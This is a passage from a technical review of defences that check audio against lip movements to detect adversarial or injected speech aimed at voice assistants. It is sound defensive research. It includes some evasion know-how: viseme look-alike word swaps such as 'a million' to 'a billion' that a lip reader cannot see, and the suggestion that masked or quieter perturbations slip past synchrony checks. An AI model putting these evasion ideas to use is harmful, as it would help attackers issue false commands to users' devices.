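Genuine and attacked clips overlap partly because the recordings are short. In *PVSync*, Stephen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested SyncNet on 3,698 ordinary video clips, which they had first aligned using SyncNet's own estimate for the whole clip. Given only 12 frames, or about half a second, SyncNet found the same alignment to within one frame 80 percent of the time. With 16 frames, this rose to 88 percent. For single windows of five frames, the errors had a standard deviation of 6.35 frames, about a quarter of a second.

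An LRW clip has 29 frames, which is longer than either of these excerpts but still short. If chance variation alone can move the best shift, it can also make the dip at that shift shallower, so a genuine word can score as low as an attacked one.

### Why the score falls

Adversarial audio still contains the original words, which match the lip movements, so it is unclear why the synchrony score falls. SyncNet may react to any kind of noise, the perturbation designed to fool the recognizer may also affect SyncNet, or the altered pixels may lower the score.

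Good evidence shows that noise alone can lower the score. De Oliveira, Richter and colleagues (2025) measured SyncNet's scores on genuine clips before and after adding ordinary background noise in *LipDiffuser*, a study of programs that generate speech from silent video. No one had attacked these clips, and the speakers' lips still matched their words.

| Recordings | Confidence | Distance | Implied median |
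|---|---|---|---|
| LRS3, clean | 7.49 | 7.10 | 14.59 |
| LRS3, noise 10 dB louder than speech | 2.03 | 11.15 | 13.18 |
| NTCD-TIMIT, clean | 2.62 | 9.01 | 11.63 |
| NTCD-TIMIT, noise 5 dB louder than speech | 0.87 | 8.11 | 8.98 |

In LRS3, the noise increased the distance at the best shift and slightly reduced it at a typical shift, so the dip almost disappeared. In NTCD-TIMIT, a set of recordings of people reading sentences, the noise brought the lip and sound vectors closer together, so a check based on distance would have rated the noisy clips as better matches. The confidence fell on both datasets.

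De Oliveira and colleagues report standard deviations from which we can estimate how well the score would separate noisy clips from clean ones. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUC would be about 0.99 for LRS3 and 0.85 for NTCD-TIMIT. Ordinary noise would therefore give about the same range of AUCs as the attacks of Ma and colleagues, even though it involves no adversary and no mismatch between speech and lip movements.

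This noise was much louder than most adversarial perturbations. At 10 decibels above the speech, it had ten times the speech's power, and it raised a recognizer's word error rate from 9 to 89 percent. The comparison shows that the score can fall sharply while lips and words still agree, but not that faint noise would have the same effect.

SyncNet's audio input suggests how faint noise could affect its score. The 13 numbers it receives per time step derive from the logarithm of the energy in each frequency band, and a logarithm magnifies changes to small values. Suppose that, in one band, a vowel has an energy of 60 decibels, the pause after it has 10, and a perturbation adds 30-decibel noise to both. The vowel's energy rises by 0.004 decibels, and the noise is inaudible under it, but the pause's energy rises by 20 decibels.

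SyncNet is also especially sensitive during pauses, according to Nayak and colleagues' gradient analysis. A perturbation that fills the pauses could blur the boundary between speech and silence that the network uses to match the audio to the lips. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the results. The easiest attack to detect was the one-step attack, which changes every sample by the full limit, including during pauses. An iterative attack with the same limit usually adds less energy and was harder to detect.

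If the explanation is right, attacks that hide their noise under louder sounds should be even harder to detect, because noise kept below the masking threshold has to be quietest when the speaker is silent. Pizarro and colleagues included that constraint in their attacks on Whisper and other current recognizers. Ma and colleagues limited only the size of the change to each sample, so they did not test this prediction.

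### Does the perturbation carry over to SyncNet?

The second explanation is that a perturbation computed to attack the recognizer also happens to work against SyncNet. The difference between one-step and iterative attacks cannot rule this out, because one-step perturbations often transfer to other models better than iterative ones, which fit the details of the model they were computed on. A drop in the synchrony score caused by transfer would therefore show the same pattern as a drop caused by noise.

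Evidence from related systems makes strong transfer unlikely. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Push-Pull*, attacked TalkNet, a network for active speaker detection. Perturbing both audio and video, with perturbations computed on TalkNet itself, lowered its mean average precision, a measure of how well it ranks speaking frames above non-speaking ones, from 100 to 65.2 percent. Perturbations computed on two close variants had almost no effect on TalkNet. One variant lacked the component that relates audio to video, and the other used a different representation of the sound.

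A recognizer differs from SyncNet far more than these variants differ from TalkNet, since its task differs as well as its design. *SoundBreak* likewise found that audio-only attacks on models that combine sound, video and text transferred poorly between architectures. It also found that speech recognizers responded mainly to the size of the distortion and much less to what the attacker had optimized it to do. Neither study tested SyncNet, but the results of both favour the simpler explanation that the score reacts to the amount of disturbance.

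### How much of the drop comes from the video?

The third explanation, the altered pixels, matters most for a real product, where an attacker may reach only the microphone.

Image changes can move SyncNet's score. *KeyFace* (2025) shifted and rotated video frames without changing the speech, and the confidence and distance changed substantially once the shift reached 75 pixels or the rotation reached 20 degrees. *THEval. Evaluation Framework for Talking Head Video Generation* (2025) cites work showing that mouth cropping, image quality and brightness also influence the score. These changes are much cruder than a perturbation of a few pixel levels, so they establish only that the score depends on more than lip movement.

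*Push-Pull* provides the closest available comparison of the two streams. Chen, Wu and colleagues attacked TalkNet through the sound alone, through the video alone and through both, using 450 clips that it had originally classified correctly:

| Altered stream | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Sound only | 99% |
| Video only | 77% |
| Sound and video | 65.2% |

The attack on the audio barely worked, even though the attacker had complete knowledge of TalkNet and was trying to fool it. An attacker targeting a speech recognizer is not trying to influence the synchrony network, so the effect on that network should be even smaller. Much of the separation that Ma and colleagues found could therefore have come from the video.

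There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this comparison. The numerical limit on changes to the audio was a thousandth of the limit for the video, and the two scales are not equivalent, so the audio may have been disturbed less. Five volunteers could not tell attacked clips from genuine ones in a listening and viewing test, so the audio limit could perhaps have been higher without anyone noticing. TalkNet's score can also shift a good deal before its yes-or-no decision changes, while SyncNet's confidence has no such margin because a check compares it directly with a threshold. Finally, fooling TalkNet is different from lowering SyncNet's confidence, and a network can be robust to one and sensitive to the other.

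Measurements inside TalkNet show a similar but weaker pattern. When Chen, Wu and colleagues attacked both the audio and the video, the audio vectors changed by about 17 percent of their length and the video vectors by about 32 percent. An attack on the audio alone could therefore leave some trace in a score that measures distances between vectors.

The likeliest explanation is that the synchrony score works here as an indirect measure of noise. SyncNet was trained on clean, shifted speech, and any disturbance that makes the sound or the picture unlike its training material tends to flatten the dip in distance. The results could therefore arise without any mismatch between the lips and the words. The altered pixels probably account for a large part of the effect.

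### What the score does not measure

Two further findings support this reading by showing that SyncNet's confidence only loosely follows the match between mouth and words. Stephen and colleagues showed 96 people 400 half-second clips of computer-generated talking-head video and asked whether the mouth matched the speech. They then compared SyncNet's confidence with the majority opinion. The AUC was 0.705, and at a false alarm rate of 16 percent the score detected 38 percent of the clips that the majority had judged mismatched. A single human rater detected 59 percent at the same false alarm rate.

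On this evidence, SyncNet is worse at detecting visible mismatches than the noise in most of Ma and colleagues' tests, where people could see no mismatch. The two figures are only roughly comparable, because the pieces were shorter than LRW clips and came from video generators, some of which are trained to score well on SyncNet.

Speech can follow the lips closely enough to score well on SyncNet even when much of its wording is wrong or unintelligible. De Oliveira and colleagues used SyncNet to score speech that several programs had generated from the lip movements of LRS3 speakers. Speech from one program, IL2S, had an average confidence of 8.08, higher than the 7.49 of the genuine recordings. But a speech recognizer got 59 percent of the words wrong in the IL2S speech, compared with 9 percent in the genuine recordings.

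This creates a trade-off in improving the check. Newer synchrony networks are more accurate partly because they are less sensitive to irrelevant disturbances. Stephen and colleagues, for example, added noise to the sound and varied its pitch and volume while training their network, which found the right alignment from 12 frames 92.7 percent of the time. A network like this should raise fewer false alarms in a noisy kitchen. But if SyncNet's score detects adversarial audio by reacting to noise, the better network could well miss attacks that SyncNet catches, because the lips and the sound still match.

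### The missing experiment

A fairly small experiment could settle most of these questions. It would use the one-step and iterative attacks on a recognizer and score each clip unaltered, with only the sound altered, with only the video altered, and with both altered. The sound-only condition matches the adversarial audio a voice assistant would receive.

An evaluation would also need a random-noise control. For the one-step attack, an easy control is to shift every audio sample by ε, the same amount as the attack, but choose up or down at random. The check has some specific ability to detect attacks if the synchrony confidence falls further for the attack than for this noise. If the confidence falls equally, the check will flag a noisy room as readily as an attack.

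No published study appears to have done this, or to have repeated the original test on a current recognizer such as Whisper or with sound played through a loudspeaker. GhostPrefix would need a different test because it leaves most of the speech clean, so an average over the whole clip could hide it.

Rabie Ramadan's article on detecting attacks on audiovisual speech recognition with deep learning looks like a follow-up, but it does not count as a replication. The *International Journal of Speech Technology* published the article and retracted it in October 2022. According to the *Retraction Note* (Ramadan, 2022), the publisher investigated a guest-edited issue and found problems in a number of its articles, including this one. The concerns included compromised editorial handling and peer review, inappropriate or irrelevant references, and articles outside the scope of the journal or issue.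 The editor-in-chief no longer had confidence in the results. The note does not specify which of these concerns applied to Ramadan's article or allege that the data were false. Ramadan disagreed with the retraction.

*SoundBreak*, a more recent paper on attacks (January 2026), identifies the same gap. It proposes future research on defences that monitor the consistency between sound and video, and on whether its attacks still work when played over the air.

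## Can the recognized words be checked against the lips?

Comparing the transcript with the speaker's lip movements can detect adversarial audio because the sound still matches the lips but the recognized words don't. Making the perturbation quieter doesn't help the attacker if it produces the same false sentence, since that sentence still conflicts with the lip movements. The check is difficult because programs read lips much less accurately than they recognize speech from sound.

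### Two ways to compare text with lips

The simpler version uses a lip reader, a program that turns silent video of a mouth into text, and counts the differences between its text and the recognizer's:

D = (S + M + E) / N

N is the number of words in the recognizer's text, S is the number that the lip reader replaced with other words, M is the number it left out, and E is the number it added. D is an ordinary word error rate, with the recognizer's text in place of a correct transcript. The check flags the utterance if D is above a threshold. *Zero-Shot Fake Video Detection by Audio-Visual Consistency* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used this score to detect deepfakes. *DiMoDif* (Koutlis and Papadopoulos, 2024) instead divides the edit distance by the combined length of the two texts, which keeps the result between 0 and 1.

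The other version asks how plausible the recognizer's text is, given the video alone. Most lip readers can calculate a probability for any sentence, including one they would not have chosen. If v is the video and t is the recognizer's text, the score is

R = max log P(w | v) − log P(t | v),

where the maximum is over all possible sentences w. R is zero if t is the lip reader's own first choice, and it grows as t becomes less plausible than the best alternative. If the correct sentence comes a close second, D counts every differing word as an error, but R stays small. This should make R more forgiving of genuine speakers, although the deepfake studies described below used only edit distance.

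Suppose a speaker says "bin blue at a zero please", a sentence from GRID, the collection of six-word commands that Ma and colleagues attacked, and the recognizer outputs another GRID sentence, "place red by a one soon". Five of the six words differ, so with a perfect lip reader D is 5/6, or 0.83. The speaker's lips close at the start of "bin", "blue" and "please", but the false sentence requires them to close at the start of "place" and "by". Only the closure at the start of the first word fits both sentences. If the lip reader gave each spoken word a probability of 0.9 and each false word 0.001, each false word would add ln(0.9 / 0.001) = 6.8 to R, for a total of 34.

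Suppose the speaker says "place blue at b two now" and the recognizer outputs "place blue at p two now". The lips close and open the same way for both letters. A lip reader might give "b" a probability of 0.48 and "p" 0.47, so R would be only 0.02. D would be 0 or 1/6, depending on which letter the lip reader chose.

### Words that look alike

A viseme is a visible mouth shape, often shared by several speech sounds. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses a Microsoft scheme that sorts English sounds into 21 visemes, plus one for silence. The sounds p, b and m share a viseme, as do f and v, s and z, and k, g and the "ng" of "sing". So do d, t, n and the "th" of "think", which depend mainly on the tongue. The sounds in a group usually differ in the use of the voice or the flow of air through the nose, which a camera doesn't record.

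This scheme gives a rule for the targets that an attacker could choose without changing any visible mouth shape. Write V(s) for the viseme sequence of the spoken sentence s. A false sentence t is a perfect look-alike if

V(t) = V(s).

The word "bat" has three visemes, which can represent three, three and four sounds respectively. That gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 possible sound sequences, and more than a dozen are English words, including "pat", "mad", "man" and "bun". An attacker could therefore change "call Pat" to "call Matt", or "a million" to "a billion", without a lip reader being able to detect it. Changing "turn on" to "turn off" is riskier, because the lower lip touches the teeth for the "f".

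A restricted vocabulary has few such targets. GRID's grammar allows 4 × 4 × 4 × 25 × 10 × 4 = 64,000 sentences. Under the Microsoft scheme, no two of its commands, colours, prepositions, digits or adverbs look the same. The only letters that look the same are b and p, d and t, and, if the speaker pronounces z as "zee", c and z. So a sentence has at most one perfect look-alike, and most have none. A designer of voice commands could use the same calculation to avoid giving identical visemes to commands with very different consequences.

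The scheme is an approximation. Real mouth shapes also depend on neighbouring sounds, and the duration of a closure may give a little extra information. But lip readers often confuse sounds that the scheme separates, so a practical check would miss more substitutions than just those between words the scheme treats as identical.

### Evidence from deepfakes

Researchers have used the transcript check to detect deepfakes, where the forger usually alters the mouth, the voice or both, and the speech recognizer works properly. In *Lost in Translation*, Bohacek and Farid (2024) transcribed each video's audio with a speech recognizer and, separately, its mouth movements with an automated lip reader. They tested the method on their own controlled dataset and on fakes found in circulation, with clips of varying length and resolution. The two transcripts disagreed significantly more in lip-sync deepfakes,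 in which only the mouth and jaw have been altered, than in authentic videos.

Koutlis and Papadopoulos used three public collections to test a simple threshold on the difference between the two transcripts. The AUC was 0.93 on FakeAVCeleb, where the fake videos are altered throughout, and 0.78 on LAV-DF, where only parts are altered. It fell to 0.63 on AV-Deepfake1M, where the altered parts are on average half as long as in LAV-DF. Some genuine videos had difference scores above 0.8 out of 1, so even a very large difference does not prove an attack.

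The same dilution would affect adversarial audio. Changing one word in a twelve-word sentence, for example by removing "not", adds about 8 percentage points to D, which is less than the normal error rate of a good lip reader. As with synchrony scores, scoring short stretches separately would help but leave less evidence for each decision.

Li and colleagues compared a transcript check with a synchrony check on FakeAVCeleb and DeepfakeTIMIT, a set of face-swapped videos. They used separate audio and lip-reading networks from Auto-AVSR, a public collection of speech recognition models. Neither check needed fakes for training.

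| Manipulation | Transcript check, AUC | Synchrony check, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned voice, real video | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Real voice, mouth redrawn by Wav2Lip | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Real voice, face swapped by FaceSwap | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Real voice, face swapped by FSGAN | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| DeepfakeTIMIT face swaps | 0.93 | 0.81 |

The transcript check did worst on cloned voices. Li and colleagues explain that the cloned speech was clear enough for the recognizer to transcribe accurately. If the clone speaks the same words as the original, the transcript still matches the lip movements, so the check finds no mismatch. In adversarial audio, by contrast, the voice is genuine but the recognized text is false.

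The high scores for face swaps are less relevant because they partly reflect lip-reading errors caused by the swap. Koutlis and Papadopoulos note that mouths in face swaps sometimes move unnaturally, so the lip reader makes mistakes while the recognizer transcribes the untouched audio correctly. If an attack changed only the audio, the lip reader would receive clean video, and all the extra disagreement would have to come from the false text.

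Li and colleagues also added four types of ordinary noise to the sound, at levels from 12.5 decibels below the speech to 7.5 above it. The transcript check's average AUC was 0.82 in these tests, compared with 0.85 for the synchrony check. This sensitivity to noise can make a deepfake detector mistake genuine videos for fakes, but it is partly useful for a voice assistant. If noise causes the recognizer to output the wrong command, the assistant should not carry it out, whether or not anyone intended the error.

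### Checking individual mouth shapes

A check can also test only the sounds with the most obvious mouth shapes, without full lip reading. In *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Phoneme-Viseme Mismatches* (2020), Agarwal, Farid and colleagues looked for closed lips whenever a speaker said m, b or p. They transcribed the audio with Google's recognizer, corrected the text by hand, and used an alignment program to find when each sound occurred. They then searched six video frames around the start of each m, b or p for a closed mouth.

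People who inspected the frames found the expected lip closure for 99.7 percent of 1,582 sounds in genuine videos. The rate was 76.8 percent in fakes in which a program had fitted the mouth to new audio, and 18.7 percent in longer passages that another program had generated from text. In four fakes from Instagram and YouTube, the rate rose from 45.5 to 90.9 percent after the researchers corrected a time shift between sound and picture.

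With 30-second clips, manual inspection identified nearly all the fakes from the three test collections and wrongly flagged 4 percent of the genuine videos. An automatic method, which measured the pattern of light and dark down the middle of the mouth, wrongly flagged 6.6 percent.

To detect adversarial audio, the test would have to use the recognizer's uncorrected text, because corrections would remove the evidence. False words should often fail the test. Genuine speakers in the study produced about 0.71 of these sounds per second, and the six-frame window lasts 0.2 seconds. If a false "b" fell at a random moment, the chance that the lips began to close within the window would be about 0.71 × 0.2 = 0.14. This estimate ignores pauses and the length of each closure, and it assumes that the program can assign a time to a word that nobody said.

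Short commands are the main obstacle. A two-second command would contain 1.4 sounds that require closed lips on average, and if these sounds occurred at random, about a quarter of such commands would contain none. The test also looks only for missing closures and ignores unexpected ones. If a recognizer turns "open" into "uninstall", the speaker's lips close for a "p" that isn't in the transcript, and the test misses it. A version for adversarial audio should count both errors, but give unexpected closures less weight because people also close their lips when they pause.

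Checking more visemes would leave fewer commands without evidence. Gupta (2024), in *Perceptual Synchronization Scoring of Dubbed Content using Phoneme-Viseme Agreement*, scores dubbing by predicting mouth shapes from the sounds in the dubbed audio and the speaker's earlier lip positions. A transcript check could make the same prediction from the recognized words. Using the speaker's lip positions should help with people who barely move their mouths. Agarwal and colleagues expected better results from including all visemes, but warned that a program would need to model how much each one varies and how neighbouring sounds change it.

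### How well programs read lips

The lip reader's error rate limits every version of the check that relies on its text. *AVSRBench* (Jain and Harte, 2026) tested Auto-AVSR, Llama-AVSR and AV-HuBERT on silent video. Auto-AVSR was trained on 3,448 hours of transcribed video, and Llama-AVSR adds a large language model that writes the text. Word error rates can exceed 100 percent because a lip reader can add words that nobody said.

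| Recordings | Auto-AVSR | AV-HuBERT | Llama-AVSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBC television (LRS2) | 14.7% | 38.0% | 41.6% |
| TED talks (LRS3) | 19.1% | 28.7% | 26.2% |
| GRID sentences | 66.5% | 83.8% | 116.4% |
| GRID-style sentences spoken in noise, front view | 64.9% | 87.1% | 111.0% |
| The same, side view | 92.5% | 102.5% | 180.6% |
| Zoom conversations | 110.1% | 92.5% | 311.5% |

Auto-AVSR got only 1 percent of words wrong on TED talks when it used the sound instead of the lips. Most of the disagreement between the two transcripts of a genuine clip would therefore come from lip-reading errors.

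Other recent systems have similar error rates on the television and TED recordings. *Phoneme-Level Visual Speech Recognition via Point-Visual Fusion and Language Model Reconstruction* (2025) reports 16.0 percent on LRS2 and 20.3 percent on LRS3. *Head-Pose-Aware Visual Speech Recognition with FiLM Modulation* (Teng, Zhang and Saitoh, 2026) reports 24.7 and 30.3 percent without additional training data.

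Accuracy also depends on the speaker. Auto-AVSR misread about 26 percent of words from professional lipspeakers, whose job is to articulate clearly for deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and 46 percent from volunteers. Turning the camera by 30 degrees added at most about two percentage points to either group's error rate. In the Zoom recordings, Auto-AVSR's error rate was 127 percent for clips under two seconds and 105 percent for longer ones, which is discouraging for checking short voice commands.

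Lip readers make far fewer errors when they are trained on the expected commands. *NAVIR* (Delimpasis, Moraiti and colleagues, 2026) lists published lip readers trained on GRID with error rates of 1.8 to 4.8 percent for familiar speakers and 9.7 to 11.4 percent for new ones. The paper's own system, which controls a robot arm using both sound and lips, searches only word sequences that can form a valid command. A transcript check for a fixed set of commands could restrict its alternatives in the same way.

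The table uses a simple model to estimate how these error rates affect the check. The model assumes that a lip reader misreads each word of a six-word sentence independently and always disagrees with a word the attacker has changed. Each row uses the lowest alarm threshold that keeps false alarms below 2 percent. No threshold achieves this in the last row, so there the check raises an alarm only if all six words differ.

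| Lip reader's error rate | Differing words needed for an alarm | False alarms | Caught: one word changed | Caught: two words changed | Caught: five words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0.6% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 3 | 1.6% | 8% | 34% | 100% |
| 25% | 5 | 0.5% | 2% | 5% | 100% |
| 66.5% | 6 | 8.6% | 13% | 20% | 67% |

A moderately accurate lip reader can catch a completely different sentence, but even a very good one usually misses a single changed word. The model underestimates the false alarm rate because real errors cluster. A badly lit or mumbled clip tends to produce many mistakes at once.

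### Making better use of a poor lip reader

Comparing words by spelling ignores evidence from how they sound and how they look on the lips. In *AVSRBench*, AV-HuBERT transcribed the audio of "place blue in b 7 please" as "place blew and be 7 please". From the lips alone, it produced "but it's blue and pizzaval bees". A word-by-word comparison would penalize "blew" and "be", although they sound the same as the correct words. It would also give no credit for "but", which starts with the same closed lips as "place".

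Converting both texts to visemes before calculating the edit distance would avoid some of these false differences. This would merge b with p, but the comparison would lose nothing because the camera cannot tell them apart. In *The Lipreading Gap*, Jain and Harte tested lip readers on 2,189 isolated words. The larger of two Auto-AVSR models had a word error rate of 65 percent, but its viseme sequences matched the correct ones with an average score of 0.82 out of 1. Human participants had a word error rate of 83 percent and a viseme score of 0.53.

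But a correct viseme in the output doesn't always come from the video. A text-only program that received the first three sounds of each isolated word guessed 41 percent of the words correctly, while the larger Auto-AVSR model got 35 percent right from the lips. The lip-reading models' errors also correlated more strongly with how rare a word was in their training data than with how hard it was for people to lip-read (average correlations of 0.35 and 0.22). *From Hype to Insight* (2025) likewise suggests that large language models improve lip reading mainly by predicting words better, rather than by extracting more from lip movements.

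This bias could help an attacker. If the speaker says something unusual and the false sentence is a common phrase, the lip reader may prefer the false one. A genuine but unusual name, meanwhile, could cause a false alarm. One possible correction is to subtract the probability that a language model would give the sentence without any video:

L(w) = log P(w | v) − log P(w)

By Bayes' rule, L(w) equals log P(v | w) plus a constant that is the same for every sentence, so it measures how well the video fits the words. The check would compare L(t) with the highest L(w) among the lip reader's leading candidates. For phrases that look identical on the lips, the difference should be close to zero, however common either phrase is. In GRID the correction changes nothing, because all valid sentences are about equally likely. In open conversation it might matter a great deal, but it would need a good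 estimate of P(w). An unrestricted search could also favour bizarre sentences because they are rare.

### Why the lip reader must be separate

An audiovisual recognizer processes both sound and lips, but its combined output is poor visual evidence because it mostly follows the sound. When Jain and Harte moved from a front view to a side view in *AVSRBench*, Auto-AVSR's error rate from lips alone rose from 65 to 93 percent. With sound and lips together, it barely changed, from 11.6 to 11.9 percent. An attack on the sound could therefore change the combined transcript too. Comparing that transcript with the text being checked would not be an independent test, because both would come from the same altered audio.

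Koutlis and Papadopoulos give a related reason for encoding sound and video separately. A joint encoder can fill gaps in one stream with information from the other, which hides the disagreement the detector needs. They still got nearly the same results on FakeAVCeleb with features from AV-HuBERT, which learns from both streams together. Keeping sound out of the lip reader while it runs probably matters more than training it on video alone.

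If the attacker could alter only the sound, running the attacked recognizer with its audio input switched off would be enough to check the words against the lips. If the attacker can also alter the video, as in the experiment by Ma and colleagues, a perturbation computed against the recognizer could also mislead its lip-reading part. With a separately trained lip reader, the attacker would have to fool a second network.

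The recognized text has to come from the recognizer that the product uses. A check that runs a second recognizer could miss the attack, because perturbations often fail to carry over between models. The second recognizer might output the words the person really said, which would match the lips while the product acted on the false text. Detectors such as DiMoDif have the same problem. DiMoDif compares internal features from its own sound and lip networks and never receives the product's transcript.

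### A check that nobody seems to have tested

No published study appears to have tested a transcript check on adversarial audio. Ma and colleagues used only the synchrony between sound and video, and left better measures of their relationship to future work. Their attacks on GRID would be a convenient starting point, because lip-reading models trained on GRID are accurate and the possible sentences are known.

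A random GRID sentence matches the spoken one in an average of 1.14 of its six words (four slots have a one-in-four chance of matching, one has a one-in-25 chance and one has a one-in-ten chance), so 4.86 words differ. As a rough prediction, a lip reader with a 10 percent error rate should therefore catch nearly all attacks that make the recognizer output exactly a random target sentence, if the attacker doesn't alter the video. That would be far better than the synchrony score's result on the same kind of attack.

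Partly targeted attacks, whose output can differ from the target in up to three words, would be harder to catch. If the target differs from the spoken sentence in five words, the output could differ from the spoken sentence in only two, and the simple model would catch only 34 percent of such two-word changes. Quiet attacks also tended to produce only part of the target. At the tightest limits on sound and video, 42 percent of partly targeted attacks succeeded but only 2 percent of fully targeted ones. An evaluation should therefore report results by the number of words changed. It should also include targets that look like the spoken words on the lips, such as those that swap "b" for "p", because a high detection rate on these would suggest that the check was reacting to something other than the lips.

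## Does the check catch speech that the visible person never spoke?

Replaced or injected speech doesn't match the speaker's lip movements, so a synchrony check has a mismatch to detect. In the best direct test of replaced speech, a purpose-built detector caught about 96 percent of it with few false alarms. The evidence on injected commands is indirect and comes mostly from active speaker detection, where several programs accept a stranger's voice as long as the visible person's mouth is moving.

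### A test of replaced speech

Zong and colleagues built a benchmark called SyncSpeech from LRS3, a collection of TED talks. Its test set includes 320 genuine videos and 640 spliced videos, in which only the soundtrack is false. Half of the spliced videos use another person's speech, and half use other speech by the same person. The remaining test videos are retalked.

Zong and colleagues trained C-MIND, their frame-by-frame detector, on 20,000 genuine and 20,000 manipulated videos. It examines two seconds at a time, using 50 grayscale images of the mouth, each 96 pixels square, and the audio energy in 80 frequency bands, measured every 10 milliseconds. The researchers first trained the two encoders to verify a speaker's identity from the voice and lip movements. They then froze the encoders and trained only the layers that compare the streams and output a decision.

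The table shows the share of videos that C-MIND flagged, alongside the results for SyncNet and for ten people who judged videos from the benchmark:

| Videos | C-MIND | SyncNet | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.9% | 74.4% | 8.4% |
| Spliced, another person's speech | 95.6% | 79.1% (both spliced groups) | 13.4% missed, 86.6% flagged |
| Spliced, same person's speech | 95.9% | 79.1% (both spliced groups) | 11.6% missed, 88.4% flagged |

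C-MIND wrongly flagged three of the 320 genuine videos. With so few errors, the true false-alarm rate on similar videos is plausibly between 0.3 and 2.7 percent. The detection rate depends on whether the speaker was in the training data. For speakers who were, C-MIND caught 97.5 percent of splices with another person's speech and 99.4 percent of splices with the same person's speech. For new speakers, it caught 93.8 and 92.5 percent, respectively. About 93 percent is the better estimate for a product, since it has to work for customers who were not in its training data.

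Every splice replaced the whole soundtrack. An unrelated sentence has pauses and syllables in different places, so the lips sometimes move during silence or stay closed during speech. The result therefore doesn't show that C-MIND would detect a single false word in an otherwise genuine recording. Zong and colleagues also did not test compressed video, low resolution or background noise, all of which are common in video calls.

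### Why the same speaker's voice makes a cleaner test

When the false speech comes from another person, a detector can catch it through a mismatch between the voice and the face. C-MIND might be especially good at this because its encoders learned to identify speakers. Speech from the same person removes that clue. The video is also genuine, so there are no redrawn mouths to reveal the splice, and the main evidence left is how the sound relates to the lip movements.

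C-MIND caught 307 of the 320 videos spliced with the same person's speech and 306 of those spliced with another person's. It therefore doesn't seem to need a mismatch between voice and face, although Zong and colleagues describe same-speaker attacks as harder. The identity training still helped, since a detector trained entirely from scratch caught only 91.9 percent of splices with another person's speech and 93.8 percent of those with the same person's.

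The altered speed of some replacement utterances could also leave traces that a detector learns to recognize from the sound alone, but one result is evidence against this. The version of the detector that pooled each stream over the whole clip received the same altered sound, yet it flagged spliced videos no more often than genuine ones. Pooling should not have removed an obvious trace of stretching.

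The comparison between the mouth and the full face is harder to interpret. With full-face images, the frame-by-frame detector flagged about 59 percent of spliced videos but also 54 percent of genuine ones. Zong and colleagues suggest that head pose, skin texture and expression dilute the evidence from the mouth. But a full-face image still contains the mouth, and other synchrony networks work well with faces, so the poor result may be due more to this network and its training than to the use of full-face images.

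### An implausibly poor result for SyncNet

Zong and colleagues reproduced SyncNet as a baseline, and it barely separated genuine videos from spliced ones. A badly chosen threshold can't fully explain this. The threshold was strict enough to reject 74 percent of the genuine videos, so it would also have rejected nearly all the spliced ones if the two groups had clearly different scores. If the scores follow two bell curves of equal width, these error rates imply an AUC of only about 0.54.

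The SyncNet baseline in SyncSpeech conflicts with other evidence. Prajwal and colleagues found a much higher average SyncNet confidence for original speech than for randomly chosen speech. In a separate test of swapped soundtracks, described below, SyncNet did about as well as a detector trained specifically to reject them. The SyncSpeech result probably reflects a problem in the reproduction or in how the researchers turned SyncNet's output into a score, so it is weak evidence that SyncNet cannot detect replaced speech.

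### Finding out who is talking

To catch an injected command, the check must determine whether the person in view produced the sound. *C3ASD* (Hong, Park and Kwon, 2026) defines active speaker detection as determining whether a visible person in a video is speaking at each moment. The program tracks a face across frames, encodes the face and the sound, combines the two, and outputs the probability that the person is speaking in each frame.

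SyncNet can catch speech that the visible person never spoke if it is combined with separate labels showing when someone is speaking. *Look Who's Talking* (2021) describes a rule that marks a face as speaking only if the match between lips and sound is above a threshold and the labels show speech at that moment. In a product, a voice activity detector, which distinguishes speech from silence and other sounds, could supply the labels.

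*Is Someone Speaking?* (2021), which introduced the speaker detector TalkNet, lists five combinations of sound and lip movement. For a voice assistant, they reduce to four cases:

| Case | Recorded sound | Lips | Response to a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user is speaking | Speech | Moving in step with it | Allow |
| Someone or something else is speaking | Speech | Still, or moving out of step | Block |
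| The user's mouth moves without speech | No speech | Moving, as in chewing or smiling | Block |
| Nobody is audible | No speech | Still | Block |

The "recorded sound" is what reaches the software, which can differ from what people in the room hear. An ultrasonic or laser command is silent in the room but becomes speech in the recording, so it belongs in the second case. The last two cases are included because a recognizer can output words even when the recording contains no speech, as when the GhostPrefix attack uses a specially shaped chime. A check that starts only when a voice activity detector reports speech could miss this, so the check should run whenever the recognizer outputs a command.

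To make one decision per command, a developer could average the speaking probability p(t) over the set W of frames that the recognized words occupy:

S = (1 / |W|) · Σ p(t), for t in W

The assistant would allow the command if S is above a threshold. At 25 frames a second, a command lasting 1.6 seconds gives 40 probabilities to average. The average covers only these frames because a user may speak normally just before or after an injected command.

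With several people in view, the assistant would have to accept a command that matches any of them, which gives a false command more chances to pass. If each talking person has a 5 percent chance of seeming to match it, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of four people matches is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. The check also doesn't establish whether the speaker is allowed to give the command, so a visitor who asks the assistant to unlock the door would pass.

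### Many speaker detectors hardly compare lips with sound

The second row of the table covers two cases. The easier one is when the user's lips are still, because the program only has to detect speech without lip movement. It is harder when the user is talking to someone else, chewing or laughing, because the program has to determine that the movement doesn't match the sound.

Wuerkaixi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Audio-visual Synchronization for Active Speaker Detection*, tested the hard case, where the lips move and speech is heard but the two do not match. They took videos of people talking and replaced the speech with speech from other videos. They labelled these passages "not speaking" and mixed the altered videos with an equal number of originals.

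TalkNet's mean average precision fell from 96.6 to 55.3 percent on ASW, a collection of YouTube interviews, debates and talk shows. A detector that scored swapped and genuine speech the same would get roughly 50 percent on this mixture, because about half of its highest-ranked passages would be false. TalkNet could therefore barely tell the two apart.

Wuerkaixi and colleagues then investigated what such detectors learn. They trained one network to detect voices from audio alone and another to detect lip movement from video alone, then multiplied the two probabilities. On AVA, the standard collection of film clips, this combination scored 90.7 percent, compared with 92.3 percent for TalkNet. In ordinary footage, a person whose lips move while someone is audible is usually the speaker, so a detector can score well without checking whether the lips match the audio.

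AVA also contains dubbed films and labels the actors as speaking, although the voices belong to other people. Some of its examples therefore train a detector to accept the wrong voice. This labelling may suit film indexing, but a security check needs to reject speech that the visible person never spoke.

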